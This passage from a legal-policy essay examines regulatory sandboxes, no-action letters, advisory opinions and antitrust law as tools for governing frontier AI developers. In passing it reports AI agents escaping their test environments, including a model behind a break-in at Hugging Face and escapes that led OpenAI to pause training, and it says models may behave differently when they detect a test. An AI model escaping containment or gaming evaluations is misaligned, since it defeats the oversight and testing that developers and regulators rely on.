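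The EU's design avoids Allen's main objection because firms must follow the Act throughout their time in the sandbox, so they leave with no exemption to try to keep. But this also gives them less reason to join. Even voluntary sandboxes that offer relief can have few participants. Allen notes that after at least five years, Arizona's financial sandbox had one current participant and thirteen former ones. A joint scheme run by regulators in several countries received 38 applications, and two firms reached a live test.

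### Whether a frontier model fits

Sandboxes limit harm by limiting who uses the product. If Nolla's AI chooses the wrong acne cream for a patient, a doctor can correct the mistake. The risk falls mostly on people who signed up and know that an AI is involved.

A general-purpose model does not fit this pattern. Even if a regulator limited a developer to 100 users, one of them might use the model to attack a hospital, whose patients never agreed to take part. Agents can harm outsiders without a malicious user. The OpenAI model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no public users. Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computer environment meant to contain a program. A regulatory sandbox for a frontier model would depend on this kind of technical sandbox, and OpenAI's technical sandbox had failed.

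Small tests are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If 500 patients use Nolla's system and none suffers a serious injury, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.6 percent. That limit is useful for acne treatment, where doctors already know the drugs and their side effects, but almost useless for a model that might cause a catastrophe once in a million uses.

A regulator could limit what the model can do instead of who can use it, for example by blocking internet access until the model passes a set number of tests. This is a sensible approach, similar to Nolla's stages. But Nolla's AI picks from a fixed list of treatments, so its worst mistake is fairly easy to predict. A frontier model may behave differently when it gains a new tool or detects a test, so good behavior at one stage is weaker evidence of how it will behave at the next. Nobody can end the test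 once a developer has published the model's weights.

There are also few rules to relax, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly about disclosure, and a regulator that waived their duties would learn less. A sandbox that helps firms comply makes more sense. A developer could give the regulator accounts of several real escapes from its test environments, including harmless ones, and ask which of them it should have reported. The regulator would see how the wording works in practice, and could publish its answers with the company's name removed. This would address the disclosure question directly without putting anyone at risk. It would not protect the developer from a lawsuit by someone an agent had harmed, and the courts would still have to settle the liability question.

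The EU has the best-developed framework for a sandbox of this kind, but Article 57 covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and national authorities run the tests. It is unclear whether a national authority's protection from fines would bind the Commission, which enforces the duties for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting its AI Office run a sandbox for some systems whose provider also built the underlying model. That would bring the developer and the right regulator together, but the test would still concern the product and might leave out a model used only inside the company.

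## No-action letters

A firm that does not want a supervised test can ask for a no-action letter, in which the regulator promises not to act against the firm's plans. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, points out that no-action letter programmes lack a sandbox's continuous supervision, and that regulators do not use what they learn from them to adjust the rules for everyone.

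### A request at the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the longest-running practice. For example, investment advisers generally have to keep their clients' assets with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank, but by 2025 it was unclear whether a trust company with only a state charter qualified if the assets were crypto. A law firm asked the SEC's staff, who replied at the end of September that they would not recommend enforcement action if advisers met certain conditions.

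According to the SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters*, a request to that division must cite the provision, name the companies involved, state all the necessary facts and give a legal opinion with reasons. The division does not answer hypothetical questions or requests about unnamed firms. In the crypto case, which went to another division, the request described the controls that the trust companies would use. Carlton Fields' *SEC Staff Clarifies the Use of State Trust Companies as Crypto Custodians* sets out the four conditions in the reply. For example, an adviser must check that the state has authorised the trust company to hold crypto, and must tell clients about the material risks.

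The SEC publishes the request with the reply, under a rule reproduced in the eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*. A firm can ask for publication to be delayed by up to 120 days. If the staff refuse, the firm has 30 days to withdraw its request. A firm that withdraws gets no answer and its request stays out of public view, but the Commission keeps it on file.

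Publishing a letter lets other firms use the answer. The SEC's *No-Action Letters* explains that the staff sometimes allow third parties to rely on a letter if their circumstances are substantially similar. For example, any adviser or fund that meets the conditions can rely on the crypto letter. A firm that did not request a letter has to judge for itself whether its circumstances are similar enough.

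### Who can still sue

The promise comes from the staff, so the five-member Commission could still vote to sue a firm that had a letter, though this would be very unusual. Later staff can also withdraw letters, as the SEC's staff did in 2018 with two from 2004 that had shaped how investment advisers used the firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. According to Carlton Fields' *Use of Non-Binding SEC Staff Guidance*, the staff had withdrawn only a very small proportion of their letters up to then.

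Courts may find a letter persuasive but do not have to follow it. In 2014 the SEC staff agreed that Walmart could leave a shareholder's proposal about its sale of guns off the ballot. The shareholder, Trinity Church in New York, sued, and a federal judge ruled that Walmart had to include the proposal. An appeals court later sided with Walmart, but based its decision on its own interpretation of the rule.

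Private plaintiffs and state governments made no promise, so they can sue as if the letter did not exist. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, wrote in its policy on no-action letters that a letter "cannot bind, and never could bind" either group (CFPB, 2025). It added that the policy was not an interpretation of law. A lender with a letter would know what the agency planned to do, but might still be breaking the law.

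A no-action letter can still restrict the agency that issued it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's staff let PredictIt, a market for small bets on elections, operate under a 2014 letter, then withdrew the letter in 2022 and told the market to close. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked the closure, holding that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary because the agency had not properly explained it. The decision let PredictIt keep operating for the time being but did not settle whether its business was lawful.

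### Upstart's lending model

The CFPB issued its first no-action letter in September 2017 to Upstart, a company whose machine-learning model helps banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what price. The model used information that traditional credit scores leave out, such as the applicant's education. That created a legal risk, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lending discrimination, and a model can disadvantage Black applicants without using race.

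In the letter, quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*, the staff said they had "no intention to recommend" action under that Act over the model. The assurance covered only the model described in the request and in a confidential compliance plan. Upstart had to test the model under the plan and report the results. In August 2019 the Bureau announced that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16 percent lower for approved loans. It also reported no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis. The figures came from Upstart's own comparisons, and the plan that set the tests was not public.

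The Bureau issued a second letter, lasting 36 months, in November 2020, and Upstart went public the following month. Around the same time, nonprofit organisations criticised the company's use of educational data, and it agreed to let an independent monitor examine the model. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants, a phrase the CFPB later quoted. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to assess compliance with the Act, and the monitor ended its review. Upstart's approval figures and the monitor's finding can both be right, since a model can approve more people overall and still reject Black applicants more often than others.

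Upstart gave up the letter because it wanted to change its model quickly. The 2020 letter required it to notify the Bureau before making significant changes. On 13 April 2022 it gave notice that it would add many variables, and the Bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked for the letter to expire early, on 30 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues Order Terminating Upstart No-Action Letter* (2022). The Bureau treated this as a request to end the letter and terminated it on 8 June. In the order, which Banking Dive quotes, the Bureau wrote that Upstart wanted "time-sensitive model changes" that proper monitoring would not allow. By then Upstart hardly needed the Bureau's backing, since its bank partners had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, as the CFPB noted when it announced the termination.

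Frontier developers could face the same problem because they also change their models often. A letter about one version may be out of date within months, and a letter covering every later version would require the agency to approve changes it had never seen.

### What happened to the Bureau's programme

The Bureau let its policy on no-action letters expire on 30 September 2022. ICBA's *CFPB Ending No-Action Letter, Sandbox Policies* (2022) reported that the Bureau had concluded the policy did not help consumers as intended and was not open enough to outsiders. The Bureau later gave Upstart as an example of the policy's harm. Other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving the letter, and outside observers appeared to read it as an official finding that Upstart's model was legal.

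In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the Bureau restarted the programme with much stricter conditions. An applicant had to show that its product met a need that existing products did not. The Bureau would publish the application, take comments for 60 days and invite the applicant's competitors to apply. It would not approve a letter for only one firm, and a recipient could not advertise its letter. The letter would lapse if the product changed so much that it no longer fitted the description, unless the firm obtained an amended letter.

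At least part of the revival was brief. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), which it had issued on the same day as its policy on no-action letters. The status of the no-action letter policy is less clear.

### Shareholders who wanted reports on AI

Companies can also ask whether they may refuse to disclose something. An SEC rule lets shareholders put proposals on the ballot at a company's annual meeting, but the company may exclude a proposal on certain grounds, including that it concerns "ordinary business". For decades companies asked SEC staff to agree before excluding a proposal.

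In 2023 funds belonging to the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, asked Apple and Disney to report on their use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines for it. Apple's lawyers argued in a letter to the SEC on 23 October that AI was part of virtually every Apple product, so the report could cover almost anything the company did. They also cited earlier letters in which SEC staff had treated a company's choice of technology, such as smart electricity meters, as ordinary business.

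The SEC staff disagreed on 3 January 2024, telling Apple's lawyers in a two-sentence explanation that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" and did not try to micromanage the company (SEC, 2024). *Apple, Disney May Not Exclude AI* (Tonkovic, 2024) reported that Disney received a similar refusal the same day. Apple could legally have left the proposal out anyway and defended itself in court, although Reuters' *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024) described the refusal as a ruling. Apple held the vote instead, and more than a third of the votes cast supported the report.

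The staff took 72 days to answer. The answer helped other companies, which could expect the staff to treat a general request for a report on AI in the same way. But it settled only whether shareholders could vote on disclosure. Even a majority vote would usually have been advisory, and no one would have had to report a loss of control over a model.

### The SEC stops answering

In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced they would stop answering almost all requests about shareholder proposals for that season. A company could still get a letter of no objection, but only if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The staff would rely on that declaration alone, so a shareholder could not learn from the letter whether the company was right.

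On 14 August 2026 the staff ended even this limited service until further notice. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) explained that the staff wanted to concentrate on reviewing company filings, and that companies and shareholders already had extensive guidance. It added that the Commission had never been obliged to reply. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had praised the earlier retreat in July, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Announces Decision to Stop Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026). The shareholder group As You Sow's *SEC Decision to Permanently Abandon No-Action Process* (2026) objected that companies and investors had lost a "neutral referee".

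Some disputes moved to court. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* counted five lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. A&O Shearman's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Relief Process* found that shareholders had sued six companies during the 2026 season. Three settled, one shareholder won a preliminary injunction that put its proposal on the ballot, and judges refused injunctions in the other two cases. The courts may eventually produce firmer law than the staff's letters did, but six cases are few compared with the many requests the staff used to answer every year. The SEC's staff still issue letters on other subjects.

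### Why few firms ask

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives American taxpayers advance rulings on how it would tax a planned transaction. Like no-action letters, these rulings seem attractive to anyone unsure of the law, but taxpayers rarely request them. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) examined why. In 2007 the IRS issued 1,436 rulings, while taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS. The fee, $10,000 by 2007, does not explain the difference, because rulings were also fairly rare when they were free.

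Givati's main explanation is that requesting a ruling draws the IRS's attention. The IRS audited about 1 percent of individual returns, but it examines every transaction on which someone requests a ruling. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the IRS would reject its reading of the law, in which case it would owe an extra $100,000. If it goes ahead without asking and has a 1 percent chance of an audit, the expected cost is $400. If it asks and goes ahead whatever the answer, the expected cost is $40,000.

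Even the largest companies, which the IRS audits almost every year, have reasons not to ask for a ruling. An auditor may miss a doubtful point that a request would highlight. Local auditors are also less expert than the officials who write rulings, and a company can appeal against an auditor's mistake or, if the mistake is in its favour, say nothing. The IRS may also be stricter in a ruling than in an audit, because it publishes rulings and other taxpayers will expect the same treatment.

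A taxpayer can withdraw a request when officials signal that the answer will be no. About a fifth of requests ended this way between 2002 and 2006. But the IRS then reports the likely ruling to the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return, so the taxpayer cannot take back what it has revealed.

The comparison with court cases and appeals probably understates the use of rulings. Many tax disputes are about facts, and one published ruling can guide thousands of people who never ask. Givati's account of the incentives is still convincing, especially for the disclosure question. A developer that asked whether it had to report an agent's escape would have to describe the escape, which would amount to reporting it. The incentive to keep quiet would be strongest for escapes that no outsider had noticed. An authority could reduce the problem by answering hypothetical questions, which the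 SEC's trading division refuses to do.

### Law made by letter

Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they adopt it, but a no-action letter can change how an industry behaves without that process. In a statement quoted in BCLP's *SEC Opens the Vault*, Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the crypto custody letter made a large change "without public comment and without any economic analysis", which she thought was probably unlawful. Commissioner Hester Peirce defended the letter, saying it gave needed clarity to advisers who did not know which custodians they could use.

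A federal appeals court has rejected a similar legal challenge. In 1992 the SEC's staff let Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain, exclude a shareholder proposal against discrimination towards gay employees, and announced they would treat all proposals about ordinary employees' jobs the same way. New York City's pension fund for public employees sued the SEC. The trial judge held that the agency should have sought public comments first, but the appeals court reversed that decision in 1995. It reasoned that the letter was only the staff's interpretation and bound no one, and that the shareholders could still sue the company.

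That reply is legally sound but weaker in practice. Few shareholders will pay for a lawsuit over a proposal, and few lenders will ignore a letter that favours a competitor. The staff's Cracker Barrel letter was in effect the rule for about six years, until the SEC dropped the position in 1998 after taking public comments.

With its 2025 conditions, the CFPB tried to answer the criticism by letting the public comment on applications and letting competitors apply too. But the conditions also made applying less attractive, because a firm would have had to reveal its plans to its competitors and then wait at least two months while the government invited those competitors to seek the same relief.

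### Who could sign for frontier AI

In California, a letter from the Office of Emergency Services alone would not stop the Attorney General from suing under SB 53, so a useful letter would need the Attorney General's signature. SB 53 does not mention no-action letters, but an enforcer probably doesn't need a new statute to promise not to take enforcement action. The US energy regulator, FERC, created its no-action letter process in 2005 by reinterpreting an existing rule on informal advice (*Informal Staff Advice on Regulatory Requirements; Interpretive Order Regarding No-Action Letter Process*, 2005).

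A no-action letter would give a developer only modest protection. Avoiding SB 53's penalties might not be worth describing an embarrassing incident to California's attorney general. District attorneys and some city attorneys could still sue under the state's unfair competition law, and New York and Illinois could still enforce their own laws.

In the EU, a no-action letter would have to come from the Commission. A developer could ask whether the Commission intended to apply Article 55 to a model that the developer used only internally. A favourable letter would be worth more than one in California, because the AI Act's fines can be far larger than SB 53's. It would not settle whether the Act covers internal use, because the Commission could decline to act without deciding that question.

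The Commission used to send similar letters in competition cases. Until 2004, companies could generally get an exemption for a restrictive agreement only if they had notified the Commission of it. They sent in tens of thousands of agreements, and the Commission closed most of the files informally, often with a "comfort letter". In 1980 the Court of Justice held that these letters did not bind national courts. This history supports Givati's argument by showing the opposite case, in which companies asked in large numbers when they risked losing the exemption by keeping quiet.

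None of these authorities could protect a developer from being sued by a stranger whose computers its agent had damaged, but legislators could provide that protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already protects lenders from liability if they relied in good faith on an official interpretation or approval from the CFPB, even if a court later rejects it. The Bureau's no-action letters did not count as interpretations, so Upstart did not have that protection. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to contain a similar clause.

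## Advisory opinions and business review letters

The federal credit statute protects even lenders who never asked for an interpretation. Some laws that provide for advisory opinions protect everyone in the same position as the person who asked, while others protect only that person.

### Who can rely on an opinion

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, gives broad protection through its advisory opinions. Anyone planning a specific activity can ask whether the law allows it. The FEC publishes the request, takes comments and normally has 60 days to answer. If it approves, the requester can go ahead in good faith without facing penalties under the campaign finance statute, and so can anyone whose activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects". When a political committee asked about accepting bitcoin in 2014, the FEC allowed contributions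 of up to $100, and other committees could then follow the same plan without asking.

An advisory opinion from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) needs the votes of four of its six commissioners, and no more than three commissioners can belong to one party. In 2011 Facebook asked whether small adverts on its site had to state who had paid for them. The commissioners split, so Facebook got no answer. The FEC did not settle how its disclaimer rules applied to most online adverts until 2022.

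US federal law forbids companies to pay for business that government health programmes fund. A company can ask the inspector general of the US health department whether a planned arrangement would break that law. The answer binds the department and the requester, and each opinion includes a warning that nobody else may rely on it. This limit is sensible, since an arrangement may be acceptable only because of its safeguards, and a competitor could copy the outline without them.

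Pfizer wanted to help Medicare patients pay their share of the cost of a heart drug priced at about $225,000 a year. In a 2020 advisory opinion, the health department's inspector general concluded that the plan could violate the federal anti-kickback law. Pfizer took the dispute to court, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that a company can violate the law without a corrupt motive. The advisory opinion applied only to Pfizer, but the court's ruling binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

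| Opinion | Who can ask | Who can rely on it | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Election Commission | Anyone planning a specific activity | The requester and anyone in materially the same position | 60 days, or 20 for some requests close to an election |
| Health department inspector general | A party to an existing or planned arrangement | The requester only | 60 days |
| European Data Protection Board | A national regulator, the Board's chair or the European Commission | No company has formal protection | 8 weeks, or 14 for complex questions |
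| Justice Department business review letter | A party to a proposed business plan | The requester, and only against the Justice Department | No limit; usually three to six months |

US federal courts do not give advisory opinions. When the Supreme Court justices declined to answer President Washington's questions in 1793, they explained that the three branches are meant to check one another, and that he could get opinions from the heads of his own departments. Courts also depend on opposing parties to bring out the facts and expose weak arguments. Court judgments are supposed to be final, whereas a president could ignore advice.

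About ten states do let their courts give advisory opinions. In Massachusetts, for instance, the governor or legislature can put important legal questions to the state's highest court. California does not allow this, but its Attorney General gives written opinions to legislators and state agencies, and courts treat these opinions with respect. A legislator could therefore ask the Attorney General what SB 53 means by "loss of control", but a developer could not. The office generally declines questions that are already before a court.

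### The European opinion on AI models

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, can give an opinion on any question that affects more than one member state. On 4 September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked for one about AI models. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish regulator had just ended a court case against X over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. National regulators disagreed about the law. In July 2024, Hamburg's regulator had argued that large language models do not store personal data.

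The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. The first issue was whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, which would put it outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Board concluded that such models are not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of someone extracting a person's data from it, or getting that data by accident through ordinary queries, is insignificant, taking into account every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

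The Board then considered the legal basis for training. A company that collects text from across the internet cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in it for consent, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interest". The Board accepted that this can be a valid basis. The developer must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Relevant factors include whether people could reasonably have expected this use of their data and whether they had a chance to object.

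The last issue was whether unlawful training affects a model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, the original breach may make later use unlawful too, and a company that deploys another firm's model should check how that firm trained it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, so the earlier breach does not affect that operation. Regulators can still punish the developer for the original training, and in serious cases can order it to delete the dataset or even the model.

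Much of this depends on how national regulators apply the Board's wording. The Board gave no figure for an "insignificant" chance of extraction, and regulators choose the remedy case by case. It also did not address the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive information such as health data, although text scraped from the web contains a great deal of such information.

The opinion has more force against regulators than against companies. If a national regulator departs from it, another regulator or the European Commission can take the matter back to the Board, which can then issue a binding decision. A company can't easily challenge an opinion. In April 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to an earlier opinion because that opinion did not itself change Meta's legal position.

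Meta was also the first prominent company to test the new approach. In June 2024 it had paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator raised concerns. It revised the plan after the opinion, and in May 2025 the regulator let it proceed. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in an urgent ruling that accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interest. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, which suggests that the opinion had not fully settled the point.

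### Agreements to slow AI development

The question of whether rival AI developers may agree to slow down so that safety research can catch up shows how an advance ruling compares with a statute and a lawsuit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts apply one of two tests.

Under antitrust law, some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements among competitors to limit output usually get the same treatment. The plaintiff has to prove the agreement existed, but the court does not ask whether it was reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a defined market. The defendants then have to show a benefit to competition, such as a better product.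 If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the benefit with less restriction.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, applies these tests to a plan in which laboratories tell one another when a model fails a safety threshold and all stop developing similar models until they have adequate safeguards. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as a limit on output.

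Defending a pause under the rule of reason would also be hard. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the society had forbidden its members to discuss prices before a customer had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who defended a pause by arguing that racing is dangerous would seem to be making a similar argument.

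The laboratories could answer that the engineers' ban was permanent and covered every project, while a pause would be short and follow a specific test result. They would do better to tie the pause to a joint project. If several companies tested a new model together and agreed not to release it until the tests were finished, the delay would be part of producing something useful. An agreement that only required everyone to stop would lack that defence.

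Antitrust enforcers have pursued agreements to slow innovation before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court decided how the law applies to such an agreement. The carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, whereas AI laboratories would be delaying one they considered dangerous. That difference might sway a jury, but it does not overcome the Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

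Most other safety co-operation carries less antitrust risk. Laboratories can exchange test methods, report incidents to one another or help write technical standards without agreeing how much to produce. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss rather than triple that amount. But Felstead points out that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. He suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions linked to a particular danger.

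Doubt about the law may also limit co-operation that is probably legal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects they feared regulators' reaction to sharing unreleased ones, though protecting trade secrets would be reason enough. He also notes that OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would presumably require an agreement.

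### From guidelines to letters

Companies used to have general advice on such questions. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policies and had not kept up with the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

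In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC invited public comments until 24 April on what new guidelines should cover, including new technologies and information sharing. Ferguson said in the announcement that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". As of late November, the agencies do not appear to have published a replacement.

Restoring the old text would have done little to help a pause. Its "safety zone" for research generally applied only if at least three independent efforts with the necessary resources existed outside the collaboration. An agreement among the leading AI developers would probably not meet that condition, because its purpose would be to include every important developer. The zone also excluded agreements that are automatically illegal.

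On 8 July 2026 the department revived the business review letter, a more specific form of advice that it had not issued since early 2021. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) reports that Dina Kallay, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, gave companies an "open invitation" to apply. The Division had issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, although it received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019.

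The companies write to the Division before they carry out their plan. They must supply their operating documents and all relevant data, including data on their importance in the markets concerned. The Division can ask for more and make its own inquiries. It may then state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, decline to give a view, or take some other position. It publishes the request with its reply, and usually publishes the supporting material later unless the companies show a good reason to keep it secret. The companies can withdraw their request, but the Division keeps what they have sent.

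A favourable letter normally states that the Division has "no present intention" to sue. The Division can change its mind, particularly if the facts change, but according to its rules, it has not brought criminal charges where the requester made full and true disclosure. The letter does not bind courts, private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the FTC.

People can also read more authority into a letter than the agency intended. In 2015 the Division wrote that it did not intend to challenge patent rules adopted by IEEE, a body that sets technical standards. In 2020, under different leadership, it wrote again to complain that people were treating the first letter as an endorsement. The CFPB complained similarly about how outsiders read its letter to Upstart.

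Past letters suggest which parts of AI safety co-operation would be easy to approve. In 2014 the Division cleared a platform on which companies could share information about cyberattacks, which closely resembles sharing reports of escaped agents. During the pandemic it let several drug companies exchange information about their factories so that they could make more antibody treatments. Both plans kept competitors from discussing prices, and the second would increase output. Companies seeking approval for a pause would be asking the Division to accept a reduction in output.

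The Division generally took three to six months to reply, and Morrison Foerster expects that staff shortages could make replies slower. A laboratory that had just discovered a dangerous capability could not wait that long, so the companies would have to submit a standing plan in advance, specifying the test that triggers a pause, how long the pause lasts and who decides when it ends. In 2020 the Division and the FTC aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days, so they could offer a faster procedure.

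No AI laboratory appears to have asked for a letter, though a request could be pending, since the Division publishes requests only when it answers them. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. A detailed request would supply that information, but it would also give plaintiffs a public description of the plan. Laboratories therefore have a reason not to ask beyond those that discourage taxpayers from seeking rulings.

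### The bid for an exemption

The laboratories have sought stronger protection. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government should mediate discussions between laboratories, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption.

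Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill.

An exemption from Congress could block private lawsuits and state claims as well as federal ones, which no letter can do. Congress passed a similar exemption in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for AI companies would have to define which conversations count as safety conversations, though, and the companies would have good reason to prefer a broad definition.

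The administration's first public response was hostile. On 15 September, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones work together. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and that the administration later described the request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), who write from the other side of politics, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing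 of the AI Frontier* and propose their own structure for safety talks.

Ferguson's worry is reasonable, because industries have often used safety as a pretext for excluding rivals. It applies less to a waiver limited to sharing test results than to one that lets companies agree on a release schedule. The scope of the request therefore matters, and those who call it "narrow" or "broad" have a stake in the outcome.

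On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company can take these steps alone, which avoids the antitrust problem but leaves unclear whether they can legally slow down together. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but his approval would not protect the companies if they went further. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal support was no defence for oil companies that fixed prices.

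The government has one formal way to protect an agreement between companies without a new statute. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence, and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Trump administration used it in 2020 for pandemic supplies. Officials have to supervise the arrangement, and it is uncertain whether slowing a technology would count as providing for the national defence. An administration that thinks the companies are trying to shut out competitors is also unlikely to use the Act.

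### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services took the question to court before any agency had answered it. On 18 September 2026 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they want three times their losses and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

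Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei's essay is the alleged offer, and the replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis are the alleged acceptance. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

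The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. If that argument succeeds, other companies will be more reluctant to ask for advance rulings. A judge should be wary of the argument, since a careful company may ask about conduct that turns out to be lawful.

The companies can make two arguments about the agreement itself. First, public support for a slower pace is not a promise to adopt one, and working together might mean only sharing research. Second, they have a constitutional right to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs have anticipated the second argument. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they object to the companies making an agreement without regulation or an exemption, but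 not to the companies asking for either.

Proof of harm is the weaker part of the case. Even if the court treats a slowdown as automatically illegal, customers who want damages must show that it caused them a loss. The plaintiffs say slower progress reduces the value of a subscription, but they filed six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for any agreement to delay a product. They would need to show how good ChatGPT or Claude would have become without the alleged deal, and what the difference was worth to someone paying the same monthly price.

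A laboratory may also slow down for its own reasons. OpenAI announced in late September that it was pausing training for a second time after agents had escaped again. That pause might have happened without an agreement, in which case a customer harmed by it would have no antitrust claim. An injunction is easier to obtain because plaintiffs need to show only a threatened loss, but they would still have to prove the agreement.

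The judge appears not to have ruled yet on whether the case can proceed. If the judge dismisses it because the statements do not amount to an agreement, laboratories will learn that they can discuss a slowdown in public, but not whether they can carry one out. If the judge lets it continue, the companies will have a strong reason to settle, since antitrust law can make each defendant liable for the whole group's damages. A ruling on whether safety can justify a pause would probably come only after the parties had exchanged evidence. A favourable business review letter would not stop the case, though the companies could cite it as the government's view.

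### Guidance instead of an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which gives the views of a panel of antitrust experts it chose from across the political spectrum. The Chamber asked them whether an agreement between AI companies to slow or co-ordinate new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One called a business review letter "well suited to the issue", and another wanted prompt replies from the Justice Department and the FTC. The experts preferred guidance partly because they feared that Congress would write a rule that technology soon overtook.

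Others thought existing law was enough. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that laboratories already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One of the Chamber's experts wanted direct regulation of AI because developers' own incentives had proved inadequate. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that co-ordination without clear limits could gradually go too far.

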